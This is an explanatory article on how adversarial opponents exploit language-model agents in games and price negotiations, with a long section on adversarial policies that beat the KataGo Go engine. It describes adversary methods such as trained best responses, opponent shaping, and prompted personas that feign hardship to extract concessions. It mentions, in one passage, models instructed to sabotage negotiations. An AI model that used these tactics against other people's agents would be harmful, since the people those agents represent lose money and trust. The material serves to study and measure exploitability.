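# How language-model agents are exploited by adversarial opponents in strategic games

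## Language models as players in negotiation and matrix games

Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have had large language models negotiate and play matrix games against people, simple programs and each other. In a matrix game, two players each choose a move from a short list at the same time, and a table gives both players' payoffs for every combination of moves. A model that plays predictably can lose to an opponent that has worked out the pattern. Here, the *target* is the model under test, and an *adversary* is any opponent chosen, scripted, prompted or trained to profit from it.

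People increasingly delegate real decisions to software agents built on language models. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, points out that users who delegate to the same model may inherit the same strategic biases. An opponent that has learned to beat one copy could use what it learned against the others, so a weakness in a popular model is more useful to an adversary than the same weakness in one human negotiator.

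### Turning a language model into a player

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so researchers have it play a game by describing the game in text. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) wrote each payoff table as a few lines of rules, added the record of earlier rounds and a question about the next move, and sent this to the model as a prompt. They asked for a single token in reply and treated it as the model's move. Then they added both players' moves and scores to the record and sent the longer prompt, continuing for ten rounds in all. The model itself does not change during such a match, so anything it learns about its opponent comes from the record in the prompt.

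Prompts for these games can be very short. An early one, in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), consists of a sentence announcing the game, a request to guess the next move, and the past rounds as pairs of letters. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi told their ordinary players the permitted moves, the points for each outcome and the result of the previous round, and instructed them to reply with one of two letters. Because a model can still answer with any word in its vocabulary, they assigned one token to each move and counted everything else as an illegal move. In training, an illegal move earned one point less than the worst payoff in the game.

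Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, observe that a price mentioned in free conversation during a negotiation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and that software cannot reliably tell which. Their models therefore make offers through tool calls, which are structured commands that a simulator carries out, and send ordinary messages through a separate command. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, do much the same with labelled fields in the model's output, one for the message and another for the proposed trade.

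Many set-ups also let the model reason in writing before it acts, out of its opponent's sight. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), each turn begins with a private "mental note" and ends with a public message. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, gave their negotiators a secret scratchpad for working out what a deal was worth, and had them write a plan that they were shown again at their next turn. Experimenters can also use such notes to check a model's play. Davidson and colleagues had each model write down which offers it would accept, so that they could catch it proposing something worse for itself. Experimenters see less of the reasoning of commercial models because, as Foster notes, the providers return only summaries of it.

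Small choices in the set-up can change how a model plays. One is temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Akata and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token. This is sensible for reproducing a result but would rule out random play in a game that calls for it. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that praises defection as a strategy, which would probably bias everything that follows. The names of the moves can also affect play, and models tend to favour certain letters and positions. Foster therefore made twelve versions of every question by using three pairs of letters, swapping which letter stood for which move and varying the order of listing.

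The prompts also give the model different instructions. Foster's prompt describes the earnings but never tells the model to maximise them. The prompt from Bergemann and colleagues tells the model it is a skilled bargaining agent, states its limits and suggests tactics, such as opening with an aggressive offer and conceding slowly. A poor score under the second prompt is therefore stronger evidence that the model is unable to play well than the same score under the first.

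### Four small games

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, but a player who favours one move can be exploited. The adversary in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) is a program that reads the probability the model gives to each move and counters the most likely one. If the model gives rock 90% and paper and scissors 5% each, the adversary plays paper, winning 90% of rounds and losing 5%. With a win counted as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, it gains an average of 0.85 a round.

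In **matching pennies**, a simpler game, two players each show heads or tails. One gains a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only safe plan for either player is to show each side half the time. Foster's experiment uses a lopsided version from the economists Goeree and Holt. The Row player chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match, while the Column player chooses Left or Right and wants to mismatch. In units of a base prize, Row earns *k* for Top against Left, 2 for Bottom against Right and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match, whatever *k* is.

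Let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. Top then earns Row *qk* + (1 − *q*) on average, and Bottom earns *q* + 2(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* = 1/*k*. At any other value, Row would do best to play one move all the time, which Column could punish. The same calculation with Column's prizes, which do not contain *k*, makes Row's probability of Top one half. These strategies form the game's equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own. Counterintuitively, when Row's prize for Top goes up, Row should still split evenly between Top and Bottom, while Column should play Left less often, only one time in eight when *k* is 8. A Row player who follows the bigger prize becomes predictable, and Column can profit by playing Right.

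The **prisoner's dilemma** offers each player a choice between cooperating and defecting. With the payoffs that Garcia Segura and colleagues use, the table looks like this, the first player's payoff coming first in each cell:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does is called a social dilemma. When the game is repeated, players can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's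 previous move. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always defects, a player who always cooperates gets 0 points and the opponent gets 40. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round against the same opponent and finishes with 9 points to the opponent's 13. Two players who cooperate throughout get 30 each.

Whether cooperation is a mistake in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on the opponent and on whether the players know when the game will end. Akata and colleagues note that players who know the number of rounds and reason strictly should defect from the start. Defection in the last round goes unpunished, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Even without this argument, a player who wants points does worse by cooperating round after round with an opponent who never cooperates. The game is also famous enough that models have very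 likely read about it. Akata and colleagues called the moves F and J for this sort of reason, and other experimenters leave out the game's name.

The standard example of **price bargaining** has one seller, one buyer and one object. Each side has a private reservation price, which is the lowest price the seller will accept or the highest the buyer will pay. In the version that Bianchi and colleagues built, the object costs the seller 40 to make, the buyer will pay up to 60, and the two have ten turns to agree, starting with the seller. The difference of 20 is the surplus, which they divide by agreeing on a price between 40 and 60. At a price of 45, the buyer gains 15 and the seller gains 5. Bergemann and colleagues define the buyer's share of the surplus as (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's as (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), where *b* is the buyer's reservation price, *s* is the seller's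 and *p* is the agreed price. At 45, these shares are 75% and 25%.

If the players don't reach a deal, both get nothing, so a player can lose by holding out too long as well as by giving way. But at a price of 65, the buyer would be worse off than with no deal. Sometimes the seller's reservation price is above the buyer's, and then the right result is to walk away. Bergemann and colleagues set the reservation prices this way for 200 of the 600 items in their tournament and didn't tell the players which ones.

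### Training on payoffs

Unlike prompting, reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it earns more in a particular game. The model plays many games, a formula turns each result into a reward, and an algorithm makes outputs that led to high rewards more likely. Bergemann and colleagues have the model play the same bargaining situation eight times and score each attempt by its reward minus the average of the eight, divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If the average attempt captures 40% of the surplus and one captures 60%, everything the model wrote in that one becomes more likely, while what it wrote in a below-average attempt becomes less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps its language intact. The model's learning depends on the reward formula, which can miss distinctions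 that matter. In their formula, a sensible refusal and a loss-making deal both earn zero for the outcome, so that part of the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the refusal. When the opponent is a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed while the other side trains, the learner is in effect searching for a best response, the strategy that earns most against that one opponent. The same method can therefore train either a better negotiator or an adversary.

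In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself. Researchers use this as a convenient test, as a way to run reinforcement learning without an outside opponent, and as a source of training examples. Bergemann and colleagues, for instance, had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself and trained smaller models on the transcripts. Davidson and colleagues warn that self-play can overstate how well a model does if other models would take advantage of its willingness to cooperate. A match between two accommodating copies can go well for both without showing what a less accommodating opponent would do to either. A model that trains only against its latest version may also forget how to handle earlier ones. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore keep a store of past versions and draw the opponent from it in about half the games.

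### From first matches to trained adversaries

The first studies, in 2023, mostly aimed to describe how models behave. Akata and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 2×2 matrix games against each other and against a few hand-written opponents, such as one that always defects. Abdelnabi and colleagues had six models negotiate five issues and told some of them to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. In 2024, Davidson and colleagues and Bianchi and colleagues each released a reusable testing platform. Bianchi and colleagues also used theirs to test a copy of GPT-4 prompted to feign desperation against an ordinary copy. By 2025, researchers were training adversaries against particular models. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a much larger, frozen one, and Garcia Segura and colleagues trained models in opponent shaping, which means playing to steer how a learning opponent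 updates its strategy. Several 2026 studies examine exploitability, which is roughly how much a player loses to an opponent that plays a best response or something close to it. Foster tests whether models can pick and carry out a strategy that an opportunistic opponent cannot exploit. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the models' earnings with what best responses would have earned. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has a buyer bargain with a better-informed seller and rates the buyer's credulity, meaning its readiness to accept claims it cannot check.

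The models changed over the same years, from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in Foster's November 2026 experiment. A failure found in 2023 may since have disappeared, so failures that recur in later models deserve more weight.

Even a strong player can have blind spots that an adversary can exploit. Go programs far stronger than any human blunder badly in certain rare kinds of position, which an opponent can bring about. What weaknesses have researchers found in language models, and do they show up in similarly rare situations or in ordinary play?

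## What it means for an agent to be exploitable

A player is exploitable if an opponent that knows its habits can make it do worse than it would with good play. Game theorists have an exact measure of this for games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. This measure doesn't work in negotiations and social dilemmas, where both sides can gain or lose together. Researchers can use several substitutes, but these sometimes give conflicting results for the same player.

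### When one player's gain is the other's loss

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every such game with a finite number of moves has a *value*, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee itself and that the second player can hold it to. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a strategy falls short of the value when the opponent plays a best response:

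exploitability = value of the game − the strategy's average payoff against a best response

In games that give the two players different roles, they calculate this for each role and take the average.

Suppose a target plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. An opponent that always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so it gains 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round. Always playing rock would gain 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.4. Mixing the three moves can't earn more than always playing paper, because a mixture earns an average of these results. Always playing paper is therefore the best response. The target earns −0.4 against it, so the target's exploitability is 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4. A target that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and one that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

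The game's value matters when the rules favour one side. If the player in the weaker position would lose 0.1 a round even with perfect play, only losses beyond 0.1 count towards exploitability.

A best response can be very simple. *POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a poker player who bets everything only when holding two aces, the best starting hand. The opponent's best response is to fold to that bet unless it also has two aces, so the player wins very little with its strongest cards.

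Exploitability measures the size of an agent's worst loss, but not how hard that loss is to bring about. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program with one losing line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it learns to win. This second measure is more useful for telling a rare blind spot from a weakness in ordinary play.

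### When both players can gain

In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a fixed total, and there may be no single value to compare a player's payoff with. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, give both drivers 3 points if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. In one equilibrium only the second driver swerves, and in another only the first does, so the first driver's equilibrium payoff could be 4 or 1. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and get 0, although either could have guaranteed at least 1 by swerving. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, warn of this kind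 of mismatch between equilibria.

The opponent that earns the most may also not be the one that does the most damage. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an opponent facing a tit-for-tat player earns the most by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which gives it 31 points and leaves the target with 27. Defecting in every round does the most damage, leaving the target with only 9 points, but it earns the opponent just 13. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, argue that the self-interested opponent is more realistic in many settings. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a compromise, in which each player tries to minimise the other's payoff with a set probability and otherwise plays a best response.

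Another approach averages how much each of two players could gain by switching to a best response to the other's strategy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula, which gives zero exactly when the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors get the best possible score of 0, even though each earns 2 points less than if both had cooperated. Two cooperators score 1 because each could gain a point by defecting. Piche and colleagues write that a worst-case guarantee is "not straightforward to define in general-sum games", and they test their models against greedy and learning opponents instead.

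### Three substitutes

A player's *security level* is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a defector gets at least 1 while a cooperator may get 0. Over ten rounds it is 10. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) notes that no rational player would agree to a strategy that gives it less than its security level. One substitute for exploitability is therefore the **shortfall below the security level**, which is how far below that level an opponent can push the player's payoff. Calculating the security level requires only the player's own payoffs.

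**Regret against the actual opponent** is the difference between what a player earned and what it could have earned with a better strategy. The older version, called external regret, compares the player's earnings with what the best single move would have earned if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. Arora and colleagues explain that this makes little sense if the opponent reacts. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for ten rounds get 30 points each. Constant defection against ten fixed cooperations would have earned 40, so each player has an external regret of 10. But a real tit-for-tat opponent would have started defecting in the second round, so constant defection would have earned only 13.

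*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) therefore compares the player's payoff with that of the best strategy it could have followed from the beginning, taking into account how the opponent would have reacted. Against tit-for-tat, the best strategy defects only in the last round and earns 31, so each player's regret falls from 10 to 1. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar change for long repeated games. When two tit-for-tat players meet, external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the paper's version of regret grows more slowly.

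The third substitute is the **adversary's gain over honest play**, which is how much more an adversary earns from the target than an honest opponent would. Experimenters have to decide what counts as honest. Foster uses the opponent's equilibrium payoff as the baseline. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat is a natural choice, since it cooperates with anyone who cooperates but soon stops rewarding a defector.

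The table applies all three to ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Target's strategy | Lowest possible total | Shortfall below security level | Regret against always-defect | Regret against tit-for-tat | Adversary's largest gain over honest play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 1 |

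Always-cooperate does badly on every measure except regret against tit-for-tat, an opponent that never takes advantage of it. Always-defect is perfectly safe, since no opponent can hold it below 10 points, but it earns only 13 against a tit-for-tat player that would have given a cooperative partner about 30. In an experiment with only defecting opponents, always-defect would rank best of the three strategies. The choice of honest baseline also affects the results, because if "honest" meant cooperating unconditionally, an opponent that defended itself against always-defect would appear to be exploiting always-defect by 10 points.

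Tit-for-tat nearly avoids both faults. Duersch and colleagues prove that in any symmetric game with two moves, an opponent's total can exceed a tit-for-tat player's by at most the largest difference possible in a single round, however long the game lasts. Here that difference is 4 points. To take advantage of the tit-for-tat player again, the opponent must first cooperate while the tit-for-tat player defects, which evens the score. A player who always cooperates falls 4 points further behind a defector every round.

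The guarantee doesn't hold in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, a tit-for-tat player copies its opponent's last move, so the opponent can win every round after the first by playing whatever beats its own last move.

The adversary's gain can also be much smaller than the target's loss. In one of Piche and colleagues' games, two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are often worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Models that the researchers trained to maximise the joint total earned 49.9 points each when they played together. Against models trained only for their own reward, the cooperative models earned 17.5 points and their opponents earned 50.6. Compared with play between two cooperative models, the opponents gained less than one point and the cooperative models lost more than 32. A measure based only on the adversary's gain would miss nearly all of this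 loss.

### Two ways to lose in a price negotiation

In the earlier bargaining example, the seller's reservation price is 40 and the buyer's is 60. The buyer's security level is 0 because it can always refuse the deal. Suppose this seller would have accepted 42 from a tougher buyer, and an honest seller would have agreed on 50 with this buyer.

| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Buyer's share of the surplus | Shortfall below security level | Regret | Seller's gain over honest play |
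|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 50 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Deal at 56 | 4 | 20% | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Deal at 65 | −5 | −25% | 5 | 23 | 15 |
| No deal | 0 | none | 0 | 18 | −10 |

A buyer that pays 65 has exceeded its reservation price, a mistake that software could prevent by comparing each offer with the buyer's limit. Paying 56 still leaves the buyer better off than having no deal. Whether it bargained badly is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what the seller would have accepted. If the seller had made a final take-it-or-leave-it offer of 56, accepting it would have been the best reply available.

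Two studies report these failures separately. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the buyer's share of the surplus and, separately, how often the buyer went over budget. Against a seller prompted to beg for a quick sale, training reduced the share of negotiations that went over budget from 7.81% to 0.20%. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that agents differed widely in how good a deal they got for their users and, separately, that some overspent.

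In bargaining, refusing every offer is like always defecting, since the buyer never falls below its security level but never earns anything either. An evaluation therefore has to report the deal rate along with the other figures. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the trained buyer reached a deal in about 77% of its negotiations with the begging seller. Other models reached deals more often but kept much less of the surplus.

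### Stronger opponents, equilibrium and generosity

In a zero-sum game, any average loss worse than the game's value shows that the loser is exploitable, even if the winner was just the better player. But strong players usually do well against many opponents, while an adversary may beat one target and hardly anyone else. An adversary that always plays paper wins an average of 0.4 a round against the target that favours rock, but loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors. Experimenters can look for this difference by also running the adversary against other targets.

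A strong player may also barely exploit an opponent's large weakness. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each only ties with always-rock, even though no strategy is easier to beat than always-rock. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues tested a badly flawed program against a nearly unexploitable one, and the nearly unexploitable program won only 30% of what a best response could have won. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes an expert-level poker program, reports that researchers found no discernible relationship between head-to-head results and exploitability in a form of poker small enough for exact calculation.

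An agent can depart from equilibrium without being exploitable. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* measures exploitability partly by comparing models' behavior with equilibrium predictions, and partly by testing the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The tests against opponents are stronger evidence, because in general-sum games the equilibrium strategy may not be the safe one.

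Foster's lopsided matching pennies is an example. When the prize multiplier *k* is 8, the equilibrium has Row split evenly between Top and Bottom, and Row's equilibrium payoff is 1.875 times the base prize. But Column can switch to always playing Right at no cost to itself, and an evenly split Row then gets only 1.5. If Row instead plays Top just one time in eight, it gets 1.875 whatever Column does:

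- against Left, (1/8) × 8 + (7/8) × 1 = 1.875
- against Right, (1/8) × 1 + (7/8) × 2 = 1.875

This strategy is far from Row's equilibrium strategy but guarantees Row its full security level. Against it, Column can earn 1.875 by always playing Left, which is 0.375 more than its equilibrium payoff of 1.5. It is odd to call Row "exploited" here, because Row loses nothing.

Generosity is harder to separate from exploitability because the payoff table counts only a player's own points. Suppose a player values each of its opponent's points at *a* times one of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*. In both cases the player prefers to cooperate if *a* is greater than one third. Such a player would cooperate forever with an opponent that always defected, and by its own standards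 this would not be a mistake.

Comparing how an agent treats an adversary and an honest opponent helps distinguish exploitation from generosity. A generous buyer might pay 56 to any seller, so a dishonest seller gains nothing extra by lying. But if the buyer pays an honest seller 50 and pays 56 only to one that invents a hardship, the false story has changed its behaviour. A consistently generous buyer may still be failing whoever it represents, because it gives away someone else's money.

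### How strong is the adversary?

Experiments on language models use very different adversaries. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. **A fixed script** follows the same rule against every target, though the rule may respond to the target's moves. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* used 240 such strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and found that language models did at least as well as the best of them in a tournament. A good tournament result shows how a player does across the whole field, and it can hide one opponent that beats the player badly.
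2. **A prompted persona** is another language model with instructions to play a part, such as the begging seller. It can respond to what the target writes, but nothing tells it in advance which tactics work on this target.
3. **An opponent that adapts during play** looks for habits in the record so far. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, built a poker program that reads all its earlier hands against the same opponent. With that record it won roughly twice as much from weak players as it did when they hid the record from it.
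4. **An opponent trained against a frozen target** can play the target over and over before the test begins, as Piche and colleagues' small model did.
5. **An opponent that reads the target's move probabilities** doesn't have to estimate them from past play. In a one-round game such as rock-paper-scissors, it can calculate an exact best response.
6. **An opponent that shapes a learner** takes account of how the target's strategy will change. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary learner updates after each episode and treats its opponent as a fixed part of the surroundings. The shaper waits until it has seen several of these updates before making its own, so its training can reward it for where it leads the other player.

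The order isn't strict. Shaping doesn't help against a frozen model, and an opponent that can read probabilities but plans only one move ahead may do worse than one that has trained for a long time.

Exploitability depends on the best of all possible opponents, but an experiment can test only a few. The amount an adversary wins in an experiment is therefore a **lower bound** on the target's exploitability. For example, if an adversary wins 0.2 a round from the rock-heavy target, the target's exploitability is at least 0.2; its actual value is 0.4. If an adversary fails to win, a better one might still succeed.

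A poker program can do well against other programs and still lose heavily to an adversary designed to exploit it. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested four leading programs, including two of the top three from the 2016 computer poker competition, against a simple adversary that knew their probabilities for each action. After every bet, the adversary used these probabilities to work out which cards the program was likely to hold, then chose its best action on the assumption that nobody would bet again. In head-to-head play, the competition's top three had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand of one another. Against the adversary, all four programs tested lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, while folding every hand immediately would have lost only 750.

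The same adversary could also miss a weakness completely. Lisý and Bowling ran it against a program that had planned for only a few bet sizes. When the adversary kept to those sizes, it lost 536 thousandths per hand, although a true best response under the same restriction would have won 90. When it could use 56 sizes in the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403.

However, having more options didn't always help the adversary. Against another program, it won 5,062 when it had to wait for the last two rounds but only 619 when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start, because it then bet too much too early.

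Training an adversary can also fail because the adversary never wins often enough to start learning. Timbers and colleagues trained one against successive versions of a chess program, and it learned to beat an early version but none of the later ones. They suspect it couldn't find a first win to build on, so its failure is weak evidence that the later versions were safe from exploitation.

In general-sum games, even a perfect best response may not reveal the target's worst case. Against a target that plays tit-for-tat, an adversary maximizing its own points will cooperate until the last round and leave the target with 27 points, even though an opponent trying to minimize the target's score could have held it to 9. Measuring how far the target can fall below its security level therefore requires an adversary that is rewarded for lowering the target's score.

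A lower bound also requires an accurate estimate of the opponent's average payoff. Choosing the opponent's best move against a model's recorded moves and then scoring it on those same moves would overstate the payoff, because some patterns in the record are due to chance. Foster therefore split the model's responses to each prompt at random, using one half to choose the opponent's move and the other to calculate its payoff. Prompts also need to be kept separate, because a model that always picks the first move listed can look perfectly random when its choices are averaged across different list orders, even though an opponent that knows the order can predict every move.

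## Blind spots in game-playing engines

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) describes a program that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine, in over 97% of games but lost to a novice. The result is a useful comparison for language models because KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The engine KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, using a method based on an earlier engine, AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the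 network to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the engine examines before each move. Without search, KataGo was comparable to a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

### Training an adversary against a frozen engine

The adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. But Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network about any position, although they couldn't read its weights. They started with a random network and had it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an engine in self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

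The researchers started the adversary, a randomly initialized network, against an early version of KataGo so that it would win often enough to learn. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a set threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest version playing without search, they increased KataGo's search visits in steps.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of what KataGo's training had used. The adversary relied on a scoring rule for computer Go, under which KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, even ones that could not escape capture. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like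 Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that players normally apply this rule only after capturing such stones, so KataGo had really won. But KataGo had trained under the rule, so passing was still a mistake.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched engine, and the new adversary won in a completely different way. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

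### A ring of stones

The second adversary wins by capturing one very large group. In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary started a small group that by normal standards was already lost, and KataGo's stones surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary gradually surrounded KataGo's stones in turn, leaving them in a closed ring with enemy stones inside and outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might find. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

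Rings like this are very rare in normal play. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network passes information about a group's liberties around the ring, counts the same liberties several times, and so rates the group as very safe. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, but the evaluations of many versions of KataGo changed dramatically. This shows that the ring itself causes the misjudgement, but not that double counting is the reason.

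More search makes KataGo less vulnerable but does not remove the weakness. In ten positions where it had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them at 500,000 visits. But after training against deeper search, the adversary set traps that were harder to see in time. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In all five positions tested from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move at 1 billion.

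### A weak player with a method others can copy

The adversary is bad at Go, so general skill can't explain its wins against KataGo. A novice among the researchers beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and a human novice beats the adversary.

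Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other engines that play better than any human. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such engines. The rates may also understate the engines' weakness, because the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves.

A human can adapt the method more easily. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games, without computer help, against the strongest bot then available on the server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues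 report that other people have used the method against several more engines. The method therefore exploits a general kind of position and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

### Patches and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a version of KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings. Its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97.3% to 56%. The patch had increased the compute needed for the attack. From the trend, the researchers estimated that a win rate above 90% against the new KataGo might take about 10,000 GPU-days.

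In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. For the second, they started with the undefended KataGo and ran nine rounds, each time training the engine against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved engine. The third was a new engine built around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network is designed to pick up local patterns. If the convolutional design caused the weakness, the new engine should have been safe.

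The table shows how often an adversary that captures rings beat each engine.

| Engine | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Engine after nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer engine | – | 78% |

The engine from the nine rounds usually beat all the earlier adversaries when it used search. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the engine, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. More search defended well against this particular adversary, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds also appear to have made the engine somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the undefended KataGo it started from beat it in 66% of games.

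The transformer engine played at about the level of top humans when it searched heavily, and won two of three games against professionals. Its losses show that the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

The December 2023 version of KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Most versions of Go have a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. One adversary led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but superko forbade it, so a group the adversary seemed to have lost survived. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

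A defence can look much stronger than it is when researchers test it only against an old adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games against the original adversary, played from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the mixed network lost 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. This is an improvement, but KataGo's own patch had stopped the same adversary completely until further training enabled the adversary to beat it.

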